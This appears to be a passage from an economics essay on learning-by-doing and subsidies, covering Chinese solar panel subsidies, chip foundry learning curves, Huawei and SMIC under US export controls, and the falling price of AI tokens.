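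Production subsidies also led to more patents for improvements in manufacturing, as opposed to new products or basic science. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues interpret this as evidence of learning by doing. Kavlak and colleagues would have counted such an improvement as research if a company had developed it on an experimental line. Part of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about learning therefore comes from how they classify improvements.

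A subsidy in one city also raised patenting in neighboring cities, according to a 2026 presentation by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues. This suggests that local growth did not come at the expense of other cities, as it would have if companies had simply moved to wherever the subsidies were. To estimate the national effect, the researchers built a model of panel makers in all 358 cities. In the model, a company can pay a fixed cost to innovate, which lowers its own production costs by about 6 percent and, a year later, those of other solar companies as well.

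In the model, solar prices fall by 25 percent between 2006 and 2020 without the city subsidies and by 50 percent with them. The subsidies thus account for half of the modeled price decline, along with 45 percent of the growth in innovation and 38 percent of the growth in revenue. But actual panel prices fell by about 90 percent over roughly this period, far more than in the model, which holds each city's underlying productivity constant. The subsidies lower the modeled 2020 price by a third, from 75 to 50 percent of the 2006 price. On a logarithmic scale, that is only about a sixth of the actual elevenfold decline, so the usual summary, that subsidies account for half of the fall in solar prices, is generous.

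The study also reports that benefits to Chinese citizens exceeded the cost of the subsidies by 65 percent, or by more than 200 percent after counting avoided carbon emissions. The 65 percent comes from an estimate that each dollar of subsidy added $1.65 to the revenue of energy manufacturers, after subtracting what coal companies lost. Revenue includes what companies spend on labor, machines and materials that other industries could have used, so the figure is a better measure of how much industry the subsidies created than of how much better off they made people.

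In Banares-Sanchez and colleagues' model, innovation subsidies are by far the most cost-effective. If China had used the same money to cover 75 percent of every solar company's innovation costs and spent the rest on production and installation subsidies, each dollar would have added $5.24 in revenue instead of $1.65. No city offered an innovation subsidy without a production subsidy, so this result depends on the model and its assumption about how much companies learn from each other. When the researchers halved the assumed amount of learning, the gain to electricity consumers from the innovation-heavy policy fell from 52 to 27 percent, still more than the 13 percent from the actual policies.

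### Subsidies for buyers

Comparing cities is a poor way to measure the effect of installation subsidies, because panels are cheap to ship. If Beijing pays someone to install panels, the order may go to a factory a thousand kilometers away. Suppose the subsidy raised the sales of every panel maker in China by 5 percent. Companies in Beijing would do no better than those elsewhere, so a comparison of cities would show no effect. Germany's feed-in tariff is an extreme case, since it raised demand for Chinese panels no matter which city they were made in.

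The national model includes orders between cities, which solves part of the problem. But its estimate of the size of the installation subsidies comes from their small local effects, which are the estimates it fits least well. It also takes foreign demand as given, so its scenario without Chinese subsidies still includes German and other foreign ones. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues list a better understanding of demand policies among their next steps.

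The model's ranking of production subsidies above installation subsidies also depends on whether a government wants an export industry or cheap power at home. If China had spent its whole solar budget on production, each dollar would have added $1.69 in revenue, compared with $1.04 for installation. But installation subsidies would have benefited Chinese electricity consumers more (11.3 percent compared with 9.2 percent), because production subsidies partly pay for panels that go abroad.

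Gerarden studied subsidies for buyers directly, using data on 15 companies that made about 70 percent of the world's conventional panels between 2010 and 2015. In his model, these companies compete worldwide and repeatedly decide whether to invest in making their panels more efficient. He estimates that each improvement in efficiency cost about $109 million, so subsidies that enlarge the market make more of these investments worthwhile.

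Gerarden estimates that if no government had subsidized buyers, companies would have sold 51 percent fewer panels over those six years, even if costs had fallen just as fast. Accounting for the fact that companies would also have innovated less, Gerarden estimates that sales would have been 78 percent lower and prices would have fallen only about a third as far as they did.

Gerarden rightly calls the larger estimate "somewhat speculative". The only kind of innovation he observed was in efficiency, which explains 3 to 32 percent of the fall in production costs. The 78 percent figure depends on the assumption that demand drove all the other savings as strongly as it drove efficiency. If only efficiency responded to demand, allowing for innovation would add 4 percent to the estimated benefits of the subsidies, instead of more than doubling them.

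The experience curve provides a rough check. Cutting sales by 78 percent removes a little over two doublings of cumulative sales. At a learning rate of 20 percent, panels would then cost at most about 1.6 times as much, even ignoring every panel sold before 2010. But in Gerarden's larger estimate, panels in 2015 would have cost about three times as much. Some of the savings he attributes to demand therefore probably had other causes, such as cheaper silicon.

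Even so, the evidence supports a larger role for subsidies to buyers than the comparison of Chinese cities suggests. German subsidies induced innovation that led to extra solar capacity, 86 percent of it outside Germany. In effect, much of Germany's money lowered the price of panels in other countries, so a study of the subsidies' effects inside one country would miss most of them.

Installers also learn from repetition, perhaps more than panel makers do. Bradt, an economist who studied solar installation companies in California, found that a 1 percent increase in a company's cumulative installations lowered its installation-specific costs by 0.7 percent, and that other companies benefited from its experience. A state subsidy for buyers drew 9 percent more installers into the market but raised solar adoption by only 4 percent.

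### Why solar responded to subsidies

To customers, a watt from one company's solar panel is about as good as a watt from another's. Conventional silicon panels made up about 88 percent of world production between 2010 and 2015, and their basic design changed little over the decade. A better way of making them was therefore useful to almost the whole industry for years. Gerarden and colleagues point out that wind power developed differently. Its progress came mostly from larger turbines, which few companies make and which are hard to transport.

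Solar also had few customers who would have paid full price. Gerarden's estimates imply that subsidized buyers made up at least half the market, and a government can greatly enlarge a market like that. The same money would do much less in AI, where private customers are already spending heavily. Panel makers at first had little competition for silicon, their main input, because they used what chipmakers did not want. When solar outgrew this supply around 2006, silicon prices surged, and they fell only after producers built new plants. By 2012 solar was using about 90 percent of the world's purified silicon.

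Equipment and know-how could move easily between companies and countries. Wire saws for cutting wafers came from other industries, and Chinese companies in different cities learned from one another. *Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs* (Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues, 2026) finds that manufacturers also shifted production when the United States put tariffs on panels from particular countries, moving it to countries the tariffs did not cover.

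The same mobility makes it hard for a country to keep the benefits of its subsidies, and it can discourage research elsewhere. *The Power of Industrial Policy* (Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, 2025) found that solar companies outside China patented less when they were more exposed to Chinese competition. China's own research has grown, and the country now sets almost half of the world records for solar cell efficiency, up from none before 2005, according to a summary by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues. The net effect on innovation worldwide is still unsettled.

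Finally, solar manufacturers had a lot of room to automate. In 1980 a typical plant made one megawatt of panels a year and lost a quarter of its output to faults. Machines handled the fragile wafers more gently than people did, which helped raise the yield to 95 percent by 2012, when plants were a thousand times larger. Savings like these run out, since a yield of 95 percent can rise by only five more points. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues expect subsidies to achieve less in older industries such as shipbuilding, where companies have already made most of the easy improvements.

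## Learning by production in AI chips

Solar factories raised their yield from 75 to 95 percent over three decades, but this accounted for only 7 percent of the fall in panel costs. Yield matters far more to chipmakers. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90 percent of output can be faulty when a memory chip is new, and that the failure rate can later drop below 10 percent. It cites an OECD estimate that yield accounted for about 80 percent of the cost of making one type of memory chip in 1982. Chip factories are therefore where learning by doing is most likely to lower the cost of AI.

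### How a factory raises its yield

A chipmaker builds circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, one machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, a step called lithography, and others etch the surface or deposit new material on it. A speck of dust or a slightly misaligned layer can ruin a chip. Engineers test the finished chips and use the faults to trace problems in the process. If the faulty chips form a ring near the edge of the wafer, for example, an etching machine may be working unevenly. The engineers adjust the machine and check whether the next wafers come out better. A factory that processes more wafers can repeat this more often, and its engineers see rare faults that would not show up in a small sample.

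*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that chipmakers moved down the learning curve through deliberate efforts to improve yields and cut costs, rather than simply by producing more chips. Some of what they learned was specific to the place where engineers had developed a process, and companies lost that knowledge when they moved the process elsewhere.

Suppose that processing a wafer costs $16,000 and that it holds 60 large chips. At a yield of 40 percent, 24 of them work, and each good chip costs $667. At 80 percent, 48 work, and each costs $333. At a learning rate of 20 percent, halving the cost this way takes a little over three doublings of cumulative output. One more doubling would bring the cost down to $267, but every chip would then have to work, so any further savings would have to come from cheaper wafers.

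Large chips are harder to make than small ones because each is more likely to contain a defect. A common approximation is

Y = e^(−A·D)

where Y is the yield, A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. A single logic chip, the part of an accelerator that does the calculations, can be at most about 850 square millimeters, according to Epoch AI. For a chip of 800 square millimeters, a yield of 40 percent means about 0.11 defects per square centimeter. Engineers would have to remove three-quarters of these defects to reach 80 percent. But with the same 0.11 defects, a phone chip of 140 square millimeters would already have a yield of about 85 percent. A factory can therefore be good at making phone chips and still lose most of the accelerators it starts.

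### Memory chips from 1974 to 1992

Irwin and Klenow studied seven generations of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, using quarterly sales by 32 companies. They had no cost data, so they used a model of competition to infer costs from prices and market shares. They then estimated how much each company's costs depended on its own cumulative output, that of other companies in its country and that of companies abroad.

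Irwin and Klenow found that the learning rate averaged 20 percent. Each chip a company made lowered its costs about three times as much as a chip made by another company, whether or not the other company was in the same country. But the rest of the industry usually made more than three times as many chips as any one company, so most of each company's learning came from other companies' production. They found no sign that Japanese companies, which were then taking over the market, learned faster than others, though many Americans believed they did.

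Allowing for a steady trend over time lowered the average learning rate only to 18 percent. Estimates for individual chip generations changed much more. The rate fell from 18 to 1 percent for one-megabit chips and rose from 19 to 32 percent for four-megabit chips. As with solar panels, output and time moved together too closely to separate their effects reliably within one product.

Experience with one generation of chips helped with the next in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved to 64-kilobit chips, seven companies entered without having made the previous generation, while five left. Each generation lasted only three to five years, so Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gains from government support for the industry might not last long.

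Another study of memory chips, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects after allowing for companies making several products at once. Learning was strongest early in a product's life.

### Contract chipmakers from 2004 to 2019

Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei design accelerators but mostly pay a foundry, or contract chipmaker, to manufacture them. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and the largest in China is SMIC. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) uses 17,089 responses to an industry survey of chip designers between 2004 and 2019 to estimate how foundries learn. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers ordered by designers without their own factories. Each response gives the price and number of wafers, their technical features and the foundry's country.

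Foundries do not publish the cost of each wafer, so Goldberg and colleagues inferred it from the price. They first estimated how strongly buyers respond to price differences, and then worked out what cost would make the observed price the most profitable one for a foundry that takes future savings into account. They treated each country as a single foundry, because the survey does not name the company. Their cost function, with the other influences gathered into one term, is

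c = K · H^γ

where c is the cost of one more wafer, H is the foundry's experience and K covers wages, the complexity of the chip, and differences between countries, chip generations and quarters. Experience is

H = 1 + Y_own + α · Y_other + μ · Y_world

Y_own is the foundry's cumulative output of one chip generation, Y_other is its output of all other generations and Y_world is the output of the same generation in other countries. The estimates are γ = −0.364, α = 0.179 and μ = 0.138. Doubling H therefore multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.364) = 0.777, a learning rate of 22 percent. A wafer of another generation adds a little under a fifth as much experience as one of the same generation, and a wafer made abroad adds about a seventh as much as one made at home.

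If a foundry has made 100,000 wafers of one generation and 200,000 of others, and foundries abroad have made 700,000 of the same generation, its experience is 100,000 + 35,800 + 96,600, or about 232,000. If it doubled its own output of that generation, its costs would fall by 12 percent, because the other two terms would stay the same. Its costs would also fall by about 12 percent if foreign foundries doubled their output and it made nothing more. The headline figure of 22 percent applies only when all three kinds of experience double together.

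The estimated learning rate depends heavily on which spillovers are counted. Goldberg and colleagues found a rate of 4.5 percent when they counted only a foundry's own output of the same generation, 12.4 percent when they added its other generations, and 22.3 percent when they also added output abroad. The estimates differ because of the prices that late entrants charged. For one generation of chips, Taiwanese and Japanese foundries charged high prices at first and cut them quickly, while Chinese foundries entered later at a much lower price, which then fell slowly. Chinese foundries would seem to have learned very little if only China's output counted, but their low starting price is itself a result of learning if they began with some of what Taiwan and Japan had learned.

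A low starting price could have other causes, including public money. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule out that China subsidized early production, though they found the same pattern in another generation and in every country that entered late. Later entrants may also get better equipment, since foundries buy machines from the same few suppliers, such as the Dutch lithography company ASML. Goldberg and colleagues accept that the spillovers they found may reflect learning in general rather than learning by doing. If the savings came from equipment makers' research, buying more wafers would lower costs only to the extent that the extra orders led to more of that research.

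The estimate of μ is imprecise too. Its standard error of 0.058 implies that a foundry's own wafer could count for 4 to 40 times as much as a foreign one. The survey gives prices per wafer, and buyers usually benefit when the yield rises above the contract's minimum, so the 22 percent probably leaves out some of the improvement in yield. The data exclude memory chips, which make up much of the cost of an accelerator, and end before the current AI boom.

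### When learning justifies a subsidy

A production subsidy can lower costs by more than the amount the government pays. Goldberg and colleagues call this a multiplier. The subsidy lowers the price, buyers order more, the foundry gains experience, and its costs are lower the following year. Suppose the foundry above would have made 100,000 more wafers of the same generation next year. With a 5 percent subsidy, it cuts its price and makes 150,000 instead. Its cumulative output then reaches 382,000 wafers rather than 332,000, and its cost per wafer is about 5 percent lower than it would have been. That saving remains after the subsidy ends and can bring in more orders.

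A subsidy of 5 percent is realistic. After allowing for wages and quality, Goldberg and colleagues found that production cost 4 to 7 percent less in six other countries or regions than in Taiwan, and about 6 percent less in China. They interpret these gaps as average subsidies, although the gaps could also reflect cost advantages that the model omits. They also estimate that when one foundry charges 1 percent less than others for the same generation, its orders rise by about 16 percent. But most of those orders would come from other foundries, which would then learn less. The multiplier also requires spare capacity, because a full factory cannot respond to a subsidy by making more wafers.

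Whether a subsidy is worthwhile depends on who learns from the extra wafers. Suppose only the foundry learns, and making one more wafer would cost it $100 more than a buyer will pay. If the experience would save the foundry $120 later, it will make the wafer without a subsidy. If the experience would save it only $80, making the wafer would waste $20, even with a subsidy.

If other companies also learn from the same wafer, and would save $40 while the foundry saves $80, the wafer is worth making. But the foundry compares the $100 with only its own $80 and does not make it. A $20 subsidy would solve the problem. If the other companies are all abroad, though, the government pays $20 so that foreign companies can save $40. Irwin and Klenow found that memory makers learned as much from foreign companies as from domestic ones, and therefore saw no clear case for favoring domestic producers.

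Foundries appear to take their own learning into account when they set prices. In Goldberg and colleagues' model, typical prices would have been 9 percent higher in Taiwan and 2 percent higher in Japan if foundries had ignored the value of experience. Governments may still have other reasons for subsidies. Learning gives the leading company an advantage, which concentrates production in a few places, and a government may pay to avoid depending on those places.

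The early American chip industry shows how a government can increase spillovers. In 1965 the US military bought 72 percent of the integrated circuits that American companies produced, which gave those companies a chance to learn mass production. The military also required its contractors to share technology. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

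### What a new generation adds

Practice improves the yield of an existing process. Moving to a new process, which packs more transistors into the same area, requires research, new machines and new chip designs. A new chip factory costs around $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024). Spread over 50,000 wafers a month for five years, that comes to about $6,700 per wafer, or $13,300 if the factory runs half empty. Extra orders would immediately lower the cost per wafer at a half-empty factory, but through economies of scale rather than learning.

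Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and H100, released in 2022, show how much a new generation of accelerators can contribute. Both have a logic chip of a little over 800 square millimeters, but TSMC makes the H100 with a newer process. The A100 can perform about 312 trillion 16-bit calculations a second and the H100 about 989 trillion, or 3.2 times as many. The newer chip has about 1.5 times as many transistors, and its clock runs about 1.3 times as fast. The remaining factor of about 1.65 came from devoting a larger share of the transistors to the arithmetic that AI uses most. The new process made the extra transistors possible and contributed to the higher clock speed. Nvidia's designers were responsible for most of the rest.

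Performance per dollar rose by about 60 percent from the A100 to the H100, or 26 percent a year, even though buyers paid roughly twice as much for the H100. Over a longer period, performance per dollar in AI hardware has improved by roughly 30 percent a year, and most of that improvement has come from new chips. Getting better at making the A100 does not make the chip faster, so learning within a generation could improve performance per dollar only if the seller lowered the price.

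Learning may also help a chipmaker reach the next generation sooner. Goldberg and colleagues' α suggests that experience carries over between generations, and they cite TSMC as a company whose experience with older chips made newer ones easier to manufacture. Irwin and Klenow found much weaker effects for memory chips, but they counted only experience from the immediately preceding generation, whereas Goldberg and colleagues counted everything a foundry had ever made and assumed that none of that experience was lost.

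### What the buyer of an accelerator pays for

An accelerator contains more than a logic chip. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two large logic chips with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data fast enough to keep them running. Packaging, the assembly of these parts into one unit, is itself a difficult manufacturing process. The seller then adds a margin to pay for research and software and to earn a profit. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of its revenue left after the cost of making its products, was about 75 percent in its 2025 fiscal year.

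The table uses illustrative figures for an accelerator with two logic chips and a margin of that size. The logic chips come from the $16,000 wafer described earlier.

| Part of the price | At 40% yield | At 80% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Two logic chips | $1,333 | $667 |
| High-bandwidth memory | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Packaging and testing | $1,700 | $1,700 |
| Total cost | $6,533 | $5,867 |
| Seller's margin | $19,467 | $20,133 |
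| Price | $26,000 | $26,000 |

Doubling the yield of the logic chips cuts the total cost of making an accelerator by only 10 percent. If the seller passed on the whole saving of $666, the price would fall by less than 3 percent. A seller that set its price as a fixed multiple of cost would cut the price by 10 percent, but a company with few competitors and more orders than it can fill has little reason to do so. A state that subsidized logic chips could therefore raise yields a great deal without making accelerators much cheaper. Packaging and memory have learning curves too, so a subsidy covering the whole supply chain might lower prices more.

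Shortages weaken the connection between cost and price still further. If there is only enough memory for a million accelerators, a better yield of logic chips does not increase the number on sale, and sellers can keep charging what buyers will pay for a million. Chinese accelerators became more expensive in 2026 for a similar reason. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT to above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20 to 50 percent more than it had quoted two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon, another Chinese designer, raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent. The same Ascend 950DT thus delivered between a sixth and a third less performance per dollar than it had two months earlier.

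Governments can also keep prices up. Under a 1986 agreement with the United States, Japan pressed its companies to make fewer memory chips. Irwin and Klenow estimate that this had about the same effect as raising Japanese companies' costs by 25 percent for two generations of chips. Buyers would have had trouble noticing any savings from learning during those years.

### Huawei and SMIC behind export controls

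Huawei used to be one of TSMC's largest customers, but US export controls ended this in late 2020. It now relies heavily on SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, those that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) to print very fine lines. SMIC instead uses older machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes. The extra steps cost money and can cause defects. If they raised the cost of a wafer from $16,000 to $20,000, the cost of a good chip would rise from $333 to $417 at a yield of 80 percent.

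The controls raise demand for Chinese chips regardless of their cost, so they offer a test for learning much as wartime orders did. Chinese programmes that steer buyers toward domestic chips add to this demand. But the controls may also cut SMIC off from other foundries' experience. For the foundry with 232,000 wafers of experience, losing everything it had learned from abroad would raise costs by about 22 percent.

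SMIC has made clear technical progress. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip that SMIC makes with its newest process, N+3. They found that N+3 packs transistors about as densely as N6, a TSMC process several generations old. Tom's Hardware, citing their work, gives 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. One type of processor core was almost unchanged from Huawei's previous phone chip but took up 22 percent less space. Huawei used part of the saved space to go from four graphics units to six on a chip of nearly the same size. Graphics performance rose by 70 to 79 percent.

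This gain came from moving to a new process. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the higher density to printing in multiple passes and to designing the chip and the manufacturing process together. Years of making earlier chips probably helped SMIC's engineers do this, but a teardown cannot show how much. Ahmad and Wagner also found that N+3 is more complex than N6 and does not match it on cost.

Making a dense phone chip does not show that SMIC can make accelerators cheaply. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) expects SMIC's N+3 process to have low yields for data-center chips, because they are much larger, the process is new and SMIC lacks EUV machines. Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect, so the same factory can have a yield of 85 percent on a phone chip and 40 percent on an accelerator.

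Huawei and SMIC do not publish their yields. Press reports in February 2025 put the yield of Huawei's accelerators at close to 40 percent, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. That increase would have halved the cost of a working logic chip. It is the most direct evidence of learning at SMIC, but it is weak, because the figures came from unnamed sources and part of the increase may have come from changes to the process rather than from practice. There is no comparable public figure for 2026.

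Ascend output is easier to estimate, but it overstates how much practice SMIC has had. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Many contained logic chips from a stockpile of 2.9 million that TSMC had made, so an experience curve based on all Ascend shipments would count TSMC's production as SMIC's experience.

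Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C accelerators in 2026 and as many as 1.6 million logic chips across the Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. With 60 chips on a wafer and a yield of 40 percent, 1.6 million good chips would take about 5,600 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei's plan would use less than a tenth of the 2026 capacity, or less than a fifth if the yield were 20 percent.

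But others want the same capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that SMIC's limited capacity is a more immediate problem for China than chip design. A higher yield would ease the shortage even if it never lowered prices, because SMIC could supply twice as many accelerators from the same machines. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Those figures cover every kind of chip SMIC makes, so they are weak evidence about the cost of accelerators, but they do not suggest that competition is forcing SMIC to pass its savings on to customers.

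Memory may be the tighter limit. The Ascend 910C uses HBM from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung, and China did not yet have a competitive alternative, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei said in September 2026 that it would release its next training chip three quarters earlier than planned, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It also reduced the largest planned cluster of those chips from 15,488 to 4,096. Experts quoted by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN (2026, *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水*) attributed the cut to shortages of manufacturing capacity and HBM.

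Production experience could therefore be worth more in Chinese memory factories than at SMIC. Ahmad and Wagner found ordinary phone memory from the Chinese company CXMT in some versions of Huawei's phone. Its density was about one generation behind that of the Samsung memory in other versions. In the 1980s, new companies entered the DRAM market successfully without experience of the previous generation, but they could buy the same machines as everyone else. Epoch AI expects the controls on chipmaking equipment to keep raising the cost of mass-producing Chinese accelerators. More orders can help a factory make better use of the machines it has, but they don't remove limits on which machines it can buy.

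## Why the price of running AI models falls

Tokens can get cheaper even if AI chips do not. How much computing an answer takes depends on the model and the software that runs it, and companies keep improving both. A subsidy for AI use would make token prices fall faster only to the extent that selling more tokens leads to these improvements.

### How fast prices have fallen

Epoch AI tracked the price of matching leading models' scores on six benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and correctly answered 33 percent of a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, correctly answered 53 percent of them for $0.12 per million tokens. The price of matching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The data ran from April 2023 to March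 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

Epoch AI has since become more cautious. According to its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), those figures are not ideal evidence because they don't account for reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, and because some developers may have tuned their models to well-known benchmarks. The newer estimate is a fall of very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

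Token prices alone can also mislead because models differ in how many tokens they use for the same task. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent in April 2025. GPT-5.2 reached the same score in December with about 5 million, but each token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

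*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of a correct answer, rather than of a token, by dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and is right a quarter of the time costs 40 cents per correct answer. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the lowest cost of a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem halved every few months. Most of the savings came from new models. Asking an existing model the same question several times and taking the most common answer rarely saved money.

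### Splitting the fall into hardware, margins and algorithms

*The Price of Progress* tries to separate the causes. It covers April 2024 to November 2025 and prices whole benchmarks, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest token price on offer at the time. The benchmarks are GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). The study fits the equation

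ln P = β₀ + β₁ · ln(S / (1 − S)) + β₂ · t

where P is the cost of running the benchmark, S is the share of questions the model gets right and t is time in years. The middle term stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, so that going from 98 to 99 percent counts as a bigger improvement than going from 50 to 51. At a fixed score, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

The main estimates include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, labeled "best-value models" in the table.

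| Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | Science questions | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Best-value open-weight models, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| All open-weight models, before removing hardware gains | 1.2-fold | 2.7-fold |

The estimated price fall for software repairs is 4.7-fold, but it is based on 13 data points, and the margin of error runs from a price increase to a 32-fold fall.

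The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it and can charge well above cost, so part of any price fall may come from a shrinking profit margin. For open-weight models, competition between hosts (the companies that run models for customers) should keep prices near cost. *The Price of Progress* therefore treats the fall in open-weight prices (the second row of the table) as technical progress and the extra fall among closed models as competition. Dividing the open-weight figure by the yearly improvement in hardware leaves about threefold a year, which the study credits to algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, this threefold gain is about 70 percent of the fall for science questions and just under half for mathematics.

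"Algorithms" here includes better training data, distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token.

The study slightly overstates how fast hardware gets cheaper. It assumes that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30 percent a year, but its source reports that performance per dollar rises by 30 percent, which lowers the cost by only 23 percent. With that correction, algorithms account for a price drop of about 3.5-fold a year.

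The assumption about open-weight prices matters more. It holds only if hosts' margins stayed the same, even though competition among them was growing quickly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 hosts by November 2024 and 90 by December 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models. If these newcomers pushed down margins on open-weight models too, the threefold figure is too high. The study also makes the fall look faster by leaving out price increases, which it attributes mostly to cheap hosts dropping old models.

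The estimate also depends heavily on which models are included. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given score on the science questions fell only 1.2-fold a year, more slowly than hardware improved. The study attributes this to many developers aiming for speed or for abilities the benchmarks do not measure. That is plausible, but it means the threefold figure describes the models with the lowest cost for a given score at each date, and a typical model may have improved much less.

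*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* gives a competing breakdown, in which productivity gains explain 103.7 percent of the fall in cost and hardware explains −0.9 percent. The method attributes to productivity whatever the other factors don't explain, so it also counts shrinking profit margins as productivity. The paper's own evidence suggests that margins mattered. DeepSeek's R1 entered the market at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's o1 cost $15, and the paper concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power. The paper also estimates its price trends from 62 hand-collected prices, and the trends fit those prices poorly.

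Both studies would count savings from experience in the leftover category, along with savings from serving more customers on the same machines. A threefold yearly gain from "algorithms" could therefore include a good deal of learning by doing or none.

### Cheaper models, unchanged prices

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks prices and weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026 and builds three price indexes that measure different things.

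The first is a quality-adjusted index. For each week, it compares prices after allowing for a model's measured capability, speed, how much text it can take in at once, whether it is a reasoning model and whether its weights are open. This index fell by 71 percent a year, or about 3.4-fold. The second tracks the prices of individual models from one week to the next. It fell by 14 percent a year when all models were weighted equally, but rose by about 11 percent a year when they were weighted by tokens sold. The third is the average price that customers paid per token, which fell by 17 percent a year.

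Suppose a developer sells a model for $3 per million tokens, and a year later a rival releases an equally capable one for $0.87 while the first still costs $3. The quality-adjusted index falls by 71 percent, and the index of unchanged models does not move. Actual prices roughly followed this pattern. Sellers changed their list prices in only 3.5 percent of weeks, and the decline came almost entirely from new models entering the market. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, Anthropic charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for its weaker predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

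Two popular models account for most of the rise in the index that weights models by sales. Google more than tripled the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek nearly quadrupled the price of V4 Flash in August 2026. Both earlier prices were launch promotions, so using them to measure AI's progress would have counted temporary discounts as permanent savings.

Zhang and colleagues estimate a 3.4-fold yearly fall in price, slower than the 5- to 10-fold fall in *The Price of Progress*. This is partly because their quality-adjusted index weights models by how much customers use them and leaves out the saving from switching to a cheap open-weight model, while *The Price of Progress* tracks the lowest price at each benchmark score.

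### A naive experience curve for tokens

Customers on OpenRouter used about 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week in October 2026. That is about 13.7 doublings in 32 months. A price that falls by 71 percent a year ends those 32 months at about 3.7 percent of its starting level. Spreading the fall evenly over the doublings gives

0.037^(1/13.7) ≈ 0.79

so the price of a given capability fell by about 21 percent with each doubling, almost exactly the usual learning rate for solar panels.

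Wright's law uses cumulative rather than weekly output, but this makes little difference. Zhang and colleagues' half-yearly totals show that the marketplace handled 1.3 trillion tokens from February 2024 to the end of June 2024, and about 2,376 trillion from February 2024 to mid-October 2026. A curve through these two points has a learning rate of 23 percent.

The estimated learning rate is sensitive to the price trend and the growth rate of output used to calculate it. The table repeats the same calculation with different values for both. OpenRouter's weekly volume grew about 36-fold a year. The last column is for a hypothetical case in which world output grew tenfold a year.

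| Yearly fall in quality-adjusted price | Output grows 36-fold a year | Output grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold (71 percent) | 21% | 31% |
| 5-fold | 27% | 38% |
| 10-fold | 36% | 50% |

Even within one benchmark, how fast costs fall varies widely. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of achieving the highest scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell 1.7-fold. If usage grew as fast as it did on OpenRouter, these declines would correspond to learning rates of 49 and 10 percent.

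OpenRouter's volume is also a poor measure of any producer's experience. The company passes requests on to hosts, so the tokens it counts are a small part of what many producers have made. Its 164 trillion tokens a week are less than a twentieth of what China alone was using in June 2026. Its customers are mostly app developers who can switch models easily, and about half the traffic it classifies is programming. In the first half of 2025, a third of the tokens that Zhang and colleagues could match to a model were free. However, they found that OpenRouter's volume had grown no faster than the total Google reports for its own products, so its growth rate may be closer to the rest of the industry's than its size suggests.

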